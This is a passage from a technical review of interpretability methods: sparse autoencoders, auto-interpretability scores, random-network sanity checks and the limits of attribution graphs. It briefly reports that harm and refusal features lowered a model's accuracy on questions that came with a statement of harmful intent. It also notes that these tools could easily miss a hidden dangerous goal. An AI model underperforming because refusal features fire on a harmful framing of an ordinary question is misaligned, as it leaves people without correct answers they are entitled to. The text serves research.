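Each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the units, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. The constant b is the same for every x. The part of the SAE that computes the activations is called the encoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

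The encoder's weights wᵢ and cᵢ determine when a feature is active, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The directions dᵢ make up the decoder. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

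Suppose a network has two units, x is (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x exactly from the first two directions, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. The penalty is 2.8λ in the first case and 2λ in the second, so training pushes the SAE towards using the single feature. Some newer designs replace this penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

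Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Researchers can apply the same procedure to activations from an untrained network.

### From a feature to a dashboard

To build a feature's dashboard, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the network, records how active the feature is at each word, and displays the snippets where it is most active. The dashboards that Bricken and colleagues published also show how each feature affects the model's next-word predictions. A hundred thousand features would have too many dashboards for people to read, so a language model usually labels each feature from its top snippets.

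Researchers then test the label. In the original test, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature is at each word, and researchers correlate its predictions with the real activations. Two versions that need less compute are now common. In detection, the language model picks out the snippets that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. The result is an auto-interpretability score, often given as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the language model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1.

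The score depends only on how well the label predicts the feature's activity. A feature active on every comma would score extremely well, whether or not the network uses it.

### What the top examples leave out

The highest activations are a small and unusual sample. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading they can be. The researchers studied single units rather than SAE features, but interpreted them the same way, by reading the ten sentences that activated a unit most.

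Unit 221 in the last layer of BERT seemed to respond to a different theme in each of three text collections. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A label based on only one of these lists would have been convincing but wrong for the other two collections.

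To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, and others contained the top sentences for a random direction, a mixture of all the units with random weights. A third group of sets was picked at random from the text. Two annotators judged each set:

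| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Sentences picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random directions produced patterns as often as BERT's own units did. The patterns were about equally strong, and on average just under seven of the ten sentences fit the pattern. Across the four text collections, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

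These patterns mostly do exist in the sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close neighbours. Different collections of text occupy different regions of activation space, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each. The direction need not mean what any one group has in common, just as "north" doesn't mean "Norwegian" or "Caribbean", even though the northernmost towns in mainland Europe are mostly in Norway and those in South America are on the Caribbean coast.

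The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find directions whose meaning carried over from one collection of sentences to another. For 1.9% of the pairs of unit and word, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the unit's activation rose. Chance alone would produce such a trend in a single collection for about 1.7% of pairs, and in all four for far fewer. But the trend runs through the whole range of activations, and the ten sentences that activate a unit most may have something else in common.

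The standard advice is therefore to check a label on other text. Bricken and colleagues likewise want a feature's description to make sense on a diverse dataset. An auto-interpretability score is one such check, but it is lenient if half of its examples come from the top of the feature's activation range. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that such sampling favours labels that are too broad.

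For example, suppose a feature labeled "animals" is active on 1,000 of a million snippets, and those 1,000 are all about dogs. Another 19,000 snippets are about other animals, and the feature is inactive on them. A test with 50 active and 50 inactive snippets would contain about one snippet on another animal, so predicting activity from the label would be correct for about 99 of the 100, even though the feature is active on only 5% of the snippets about animals.

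Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of label quality by taking a good label and randomly doubling the number of inputs it covered. A reliable measure should then give the label a lower score. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of the units, but for only 60% when they calculated it from 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. AUC fell for 59%. Judging a label by the top inputs alone, as many studies with human raters have done, never gave a lower score. Only five measures passed both this test and a matching one for labels that are too narrow.

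### SAEs on untrained language models

Testing a label on more text still doesn't show whether the feature has anything to do with learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore applied the logic of the saliency randomisation test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. The models in the experiment had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and the researchers trained SAEs on five versions of them:

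- the trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each group of weights kept its mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, which was the trained model with its input scrambled, so that each word was represented by fresh random numbers every time it occurred.

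For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, wrote the labels and took the fuzzing test.

With the largest Pythia model, the AUCs of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to 0.5. Across the other models, the random versions were generally much closer to the trained versions than to the noise control. The accuracy with which the SAEs reconstructed the activations showed the same pattern. Another standard measure is how much worse a language model predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. That measure is not useful here because a random model predicts text very badly either way.

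The noise control, which is a trained network, scored worst, while the networks that had learned nothing scored well. In this experiment, the score evidently depended more on whether the network received consistent text than on whether it had been trained.

The features of trained and random models did differ in how their activity was spread over tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. Heap and colleagues measured this spread by its entropy, which Hedström and colleagues also used to measure the complexity of saliency maps. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, so a typical feature responded to only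 one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'because'" would describe such a feature perfectly and get an excellent score.

High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though. Entropy was also consistently high in the noise control, because a feature can't respond to only one token if that token is represented differently each time it appears. Entropy is informative only together with the score. A feature that is active on many different tokens and has a label that still predicts its activity well is better evidence of learning than either result alone.

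Heap and colleagues' claim is about average scores, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. Two sets of features can have the same average even if only one contains abstract concepts. They also tested only one family of models, mainly with one language model as the judge.

### Structure that was already in the text

One reply to this result is that the SAEs were right. A random network still does something with its input, and an SAE may describe that accurately. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and give a simple argument for it. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few features:

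x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Most of the strengths zᵢ are zero. If the layer multiplies x by a matrix of random weights W, the result is:

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the strengths, most of which are still zero. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find features that are active on exactly the same words. Real layers also contain steps such as the ReLU, for which the argument is not exact, but in a small simulation with such steps, the structure was still visible in the output.

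A random network may also add structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed random noise through a small random network, an SAE could describe the output with fewer active features than the input. The same happened with GloVe vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether preserving or adding structure matters more in random language models.

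The features found in a random network could accurately describe that network. But a feature for "because" can come from the text alone, as can much of what probes find in untrained networks.

### One-layer models and board games

Two other experiments found a clear difference between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores effectively separated the two in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. It is unclear why size matters so much, but they suggest that larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to label whatever network they come from.

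The other exception comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which used language models trained on game records to predict the next move in chess or Othello. The chess model was trained on 16 million games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier research had shown that its activations contain the position of the pieces.

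This makes it possible to check features against known facts instead of labels. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 simple facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For every fact, they searched for the feature that came closest to being active exactly when the fact was true, and measured the match with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is how often the fact is true when the feature is active, and R is how often the feature is active when the fact is true. Suppose a feature is active in 100 positions, 90 of which have a white knight on f3, and there are 180 positions with a white knight on f3 in total. Then P is 0.9, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.64. Coverage is each fact's best F1 score, averaged over all the facts.

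Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. They attribute the contrast with Pythia to the data. Meaningful concepts in language are usually rare and often tied to particular words, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

The choice of measure may matter as much as the data. To have a feature for a knight on f3, a network must work out from the moves whether a knight reached that square and is still there. A random network can pass on the record of a move, but it hasn't been trained to keep track of the board. Coverage therefore measures whether features capture facts that the input doesn't state directly, whereas a feature can get a high auto-interpretability score for any pattern that a label can describe. A similar test for language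 would need a list of facts that a model has to infer, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a language model should have.

### Freezing part of the SAE at random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and instead prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In one version they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder's weights, so that chance largely determined what activated each feature. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

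They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. They then compared the two kinds on four standard tests. The first was the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE explained. The second was an auto-interpretability score, which here measured how accurately a language model sorted 50 snippets where a feature was active from 50 where it was not.

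The third test, sparse probing, takes the one feature that best matches a concept such as positive sentiment and measures how well it predicts the concept. In the fourth, causal editing, a researcher might replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

Their headline comparison puts the partly random SAEs at 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On probing, the figures are 0.69 and 0.72, and on editing they are 0.73 and 0.72. But these figures come from different versions of the partly random SAE. The probing result belongs to the frozen decoder, and the other two belong to the soft-frozen one. The table shows the results for one design, called BatchTopK, version by version:

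| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No partly random version did as well as the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 significance tests for each measure, across several designs and models. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. The gaps are often small, but it is too strong to say, as they do, that the partly random SAEs "match" the fully trained ones. Some of the small gaps are also weak evidence about learning. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish good features from bad ones.

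The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows:

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The cosine between d and u is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's, so each feature can pick up a good deal of learned content. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting point, but a partial match may be enough to do well on the tests. Their best answer to this worry is a stricter version with a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lowers the largest possible cosine with u from 0.6 to about 0.31. With this change, the probing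 score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The encoder matters more than the decoder for dashboards because it determines when a feature is active, and the snippets, label and score all depend on that. The encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so it is not so surprising that the soft-frozen features were easy to label. The frozen encoder is the fairer null comparison. Its features did much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7 on interpretability, though some had labels as specific as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

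Bolukbasi and colleagues' results with random directions suggest why. Gemma is trained, and its activations are so well organised that even a random direction will sometimes pick out a recognisable group of texts. A researcher with tens of thousands of random features could therefore fill a page with convincing dashboards by showing only the best.

### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. For each example, they added up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with varying strengths. They trained SAEs of four leading designs on these activations, all with the right dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE was close enough to it.

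When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them; BatchTopK, for instance, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

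An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. This is another case of non-identifiability, since many different dictionaries can produce similar sums. It is also a reason for caution about designs that look equally good on real models. TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to the fully trained version.

The features in the artificial data occurred independently of each other, which made the data easier than real activations, but random directions also lack meaningful relationships that training could use, which may have made the data harder. The 7% to 9% is therefore not an estimate of how many of Gemma's features an SAE would find. The experiment does show that we can't infer that number from the share of variance explained.

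### Can people use the pictures?

So far, language models have mostly judged the features. Experiments with people have mainly used image classifiers, where a page about a unit can show photographs instead of text snippets. Researchers also make feature visualisations, which are artificial images that a program adjusts step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Supporters of feature visualisations argued that they isolate what causes the unit to respond, whereas photographs also contain things that merely tend to occur with the cause. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it will usually show the rest of the dog too.

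In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a form of forward simulation. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit, followed by two copies of a new photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew the unit responded to dogs' eyes would choose the copy with the eyes still visible. Each group of 50 online workers saw a different kind of picture.

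People were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% of the time without any pictures of what the unit responds to. Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing was possible without pictures. Ordinary photographs, photographs blurred except for the important part, and a mixture of photographs and visualisations all gave 66% to 67%, so the visualisations had no clear advantage over simpler pictures. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online workers.

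People without pictures probably beat guessing because some parts of a photograph matter to many units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a person could score 63% by always choosing the copy with the main object still visible, or by always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Even with a result of 68%, most people may have relied largely on rules like these rather than on an understanding of the units.

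In an easier and more common test, participants see the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least, then decide which of two new images activates it strongly. In earlier research, people were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 80% for another called ViT-B/32. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, changing only the most activating images. It replaced them with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to.

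Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. They could still see the least activating images, so they could sometimes rule out an answer that resembled those images. If the least activating images all show corn, for example, a new image with corn in it is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit responds to.

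This control also changes which network looks easier to understand. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original test, but it was only 23 points above its control, while ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above. Gains of this size show that people do learn something about a unit from its most activating images. Neither this experiment nor the one with covered photographs included an untrained network, so they don't show whether people would do worse with untrained units.

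Colin and colleagues then designed two tests in which people can't succeed by elimination, and used them on SAE features from six image models. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a feature visualisation. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5.

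People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, with an average confidence of 3.68. Yet they scored lowest on this model at clicking in the right place, with 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for the best model. Their descriptions of its features also agreed the least. This evidence is limited because it covers only six models, whose average confidence ratings differed by just 0.3 points.

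## Attribution graphs and the labels written on them

A feature dashboard describes one feature at a time. An attribution graph also describes how features combine to produce an answer, so it can be wrong in more ways. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how these graphs are drawn at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Its first example comes from an 18-layer research model that completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

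The published figure is easy to follow. Arrows lead from boxes for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to boxes for saying each word's first letter in the right position, then to a "say DAG" box and the answer. A viewer will probably conclude that the model finds the three initials and combines them. That may well be correct, but the figure is the last of several versions, each omitting something from the one before.

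### A stand-in for part of the model

A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds its output to these lists. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with features that are easier to label than units that mix several concepts. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's calculation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already proposed using transcoders to trace circuits.

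Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP layer from there on. The predicted output of layer ℓ is:

ŷ_ℓ = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ,ℓ

The sum covers all features that read at layer ℓ or earlier. Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ,ℓ is the pattern it adds to the output of layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training rewards accuracy and penalises activity.

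Ameisen and colleagues tested the transcoder by replacing every MLP layer with it and checking whether the most likely next token stayed the same. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The share would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they excluded trivial cases by choosing prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also add up in this test, because errors in earlier layers alter the input to later ones.

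From this step on, the viewer sees features of the transcoder instead of the model's own MLP units. The boxes between the prompt and the answer in the DAG figure stand for these features.

### Errors added back

A stand-in that often gives a different answer from the model can't explain the model's answer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction. If one number in the real output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the model. The 0.8 would be wrong on another prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, points out that the outputs match only for the given input.

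The exact match holds by construction. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the entire output. The same is true of any transcoder for a model with random weights. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features correspond to steps in the model, and Ameisen and colleagues say that it does not guarantee the same mechanism.

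In the full graph, error terms are nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can label them. The simplified figures leave them out, though they sometimes account for nearly everything. For example, the model refused a prompt that used scrambled capital letters to ask for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

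### Attention taken as given

For every token, an attention layer calculates how much to copy from each earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues record these proportions for the prompt and hold them fixed. The graph can then show what information moved between tokens, but not why the layer copied it from those tokens.

To write the acronym "DAG", the model has to copy from the right words in the right order, and the graph doesn't explain how it does this. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

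For some prompts, the key computation happens in attention, which attribution graphs do not explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after option B, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

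Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a later example of what attribution graphs miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the question came with a statement of harmful intent. Features related to harm and refusal had reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A graph with fixed attention would have taken the reduced attention as given and would not have shown what caused it.

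### What an arrow means

Once attention is fixed, the direct effect of one active feature on another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature. The weight w(s→t) is how much the target's input would change per unit of that activation, counting every route that does not pass through another feature. The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say DAG" feature receives input from one feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, another with activation 2 and weight −0.3, and an error term that contributes 0.9. The values on the arrows are 2.0, −0.6 and 0.9, so the total input is 2.3.

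This sum is exact for the stand-in. But each arrow in the graph is an effect calculated without changing anything in the model and observing the result.

The graph also normally includes only features that are active on the prompt, although a feature can matter because something switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain an invented answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph.

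### Deleting most of the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the values along every path from a node to the answer and add up the results to get the node's influence. For example, if a node's only path has arrows of 0.5 and 0.4, its influence is 0.2. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

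Pruning an attribution graph typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They base the estimate on the arrows in the graph, so it does not mean that the model would still do 80% of the task without the deleted nodes.

They also give figures for another acronym, IASG, which stands for "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from nodes that remain in the graph and are not error terms.

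| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the input comes from errors and deleted nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable.

### Grouping and naming what is left

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers turn it into a readable figure by sorting features into groups called supernodes and naming each one. The "Digital" box in the DAG figure contains three features that respond to the word in different forms and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers merged the three features.

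Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also accept images, and there too human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

A group of features can be more varied than its name suggests. The 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the "Michael Jordan" box in the graph for that prompt also contains features for other celebrities. One feature in the box responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues accept such mixed groups if the features share something relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for analysing one prompt, but a reader who sees only the name will imagine something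 more specific.

Single features can also have misleading names. For two-digit addition, researchers can run every problem and see when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text snippets alone. For example, they had labeled one feature as marking any sum ending in 5, but it marks the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusal, where nobody can list every case.

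Other labels are too broad. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 12 prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active on all 12, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" represents something narrower than its label.

The final figure also leaves out parts of the graph that the researchers consider boring, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these figures account for. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give a number for one such figure, a human-labelled graph of how Google's Gemma 2 completes the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. People had sorted 21 features into five named groups, and only 30% of the influence of the prompt's words on the answer passed through those groups.

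### Testing the arrows in the model

Because the graph describes a stand-in for the original model, Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original. For the DAG prompt, they set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for each word reduced the activity of those for its initial, and "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicted. But suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" had little effect on the answer. The effect of "say _A" became visible only when they set it to −5 times its normal value.

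A successful test of this kind is weaker evidence than it appears. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the experiment is almost guaranteed to confirm direct arrows, because it holds attention fixed and uses the same patterns from which they calculated the arrow. If the graph leads from "Digital" to "say D_" and on to "say DAG", the fall in "say D_" is therefore almost certain. The informative results are further along, in "say DAG" and in the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

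The model correctly completes 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place while keeping the tens. If suppressing the features for 9 had the same kind of effect, the model would add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

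In the first of two broader tests, they removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

The second test compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the stand-in. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even an effect scaled to minimise the error would miss 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the true effect's squared length, so most of the error comes from the direction. The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers.

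An arrow between neighbouring steps is therefore more trustworthy than a path from the prompt through many layers to the answer. But the long path is what gives readers the impression that they can follow the model's reasoning. Swapping Texas for California is good evidence because it changed the original model's answer, at the end of the path.

### Graphs for a quarter of the prompts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper presents its published examples as successes and calls its figures "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Someone who reads only these examples could easily overestimate how often the method works. The one-quarter rate is also the researchers' own estimate of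 how often they felt satisfied, so it measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features, so they could not revise a label to fit the result. They also claim only that certain mechanisms exist in certain cases. For example, they show that the model picked the rhyme "rabbit" before it began writing a line of verse, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

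They are also cautious about safety uses. If they looked for signs of a dangerous hidden goal and found none, they would be only slightly reassured, because the method could easily have missed one.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to image generators and used a stricter procedure. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test succeeded. In ten experiments, people judged the generated images without knowing which came from an altered model. When a model tended to give an object a certain colour, intervening on features chosen from a graph corrected this more often than intervening on the target feature alone. This shows that a graph can help researchers choose where to intervene, even if its account of the steps is incomplete.

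### Steps that the stand-in skips

According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive graphs, several groups have re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. But if the transcoders systematically distort the model's computation, a replication that also uses transcoders may repeat the distortion.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, found such a distortion in a small model built from yes-or-no operations, where the true steps were known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which left out the intermediate steps but still matched the model's outputs.

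The Dallas prompt illustrates how this might happen. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in an early layer, and "Texas" into "Austin" in a later one. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each step. But a cross-layer feature can write to both layers, so a single "Dallas" feature could add the pattern for Texas to the first and the pattern for Austin to the second. The penalty on activity favours this because it reproduces both outputs with one active feature instead of two. Suppressing the "Dallas" feature in the original model would not reveal the problem, since "Austin" would become less likely whether the model reached it directly or through "Texas".

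The Dallas graph contains direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as a route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the direct arrows as a shortcut that the model uses alongside the two-step route. They may be right, but a transcoder that skips steps could produce the same arrows. This kind of error removes steps rather than adding them, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas step.

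Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar case. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged them all into the first layer. They thought the merging made the graph easier to read, but acknowledged that the cross-layer graph also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. An online write-up of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

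Anthropic's researchers have also published their own constructed example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their research site. A small network computes the absolute value of each number with two units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and some examples are repeated in the training data. Suppose that (1, 1, 1) is repeated very often. The network uses three active units for it, one for each number, but a transcoder could use a single feature that recognises the whole example and outputs (1, 1, 1). The output would be correct, but the graph would show the network recognising the example when it had calculated each absolute value separately.

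### The missing comparisons

*Circuit Tracing* does not include a graph from a randomised network, so it doesn't show how much of a typical graph depends on training. Some parts might appear without it. Most features in Heap and colleagues' random language models responded to only one or a few tokens, so a random model's graph could well have a clear "Digital" box. It is less likely to have a "say DAG" box, because a random model hasn't been trained to produce "DAG" after this prompt. If so, the lower half of the figure would be poor evidence of learning and the upper half better evidence, but someone would have to test this.

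*Circuit Tracing* has no experiment on readers either, so it can't show whether seeing the DAG figure makes someone better at predicting how the model will complete another acronym, or only more confident. Lindsey and colleagues report that, to a trained eye, key mechanisms "can pop out in under ten minutes", and the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. A misleading graph could seem just as clear. A simple test would be to give some readers a graph with shuffled arrows and compare their confidence and predictions with those of readers who saw the real one.

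### How the developers see the method now

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called the method a "stepping stone" and thought they would quite likely publish significantly different methods later. By October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey were describing in *Circuits Updates* improvements to the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months and towards describing models at other levels of detail, partly because of a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by current models. In *A Pragmatic Vision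 for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neither shift shows that the published graphs are wrong.

### Labels from an automatic procedure

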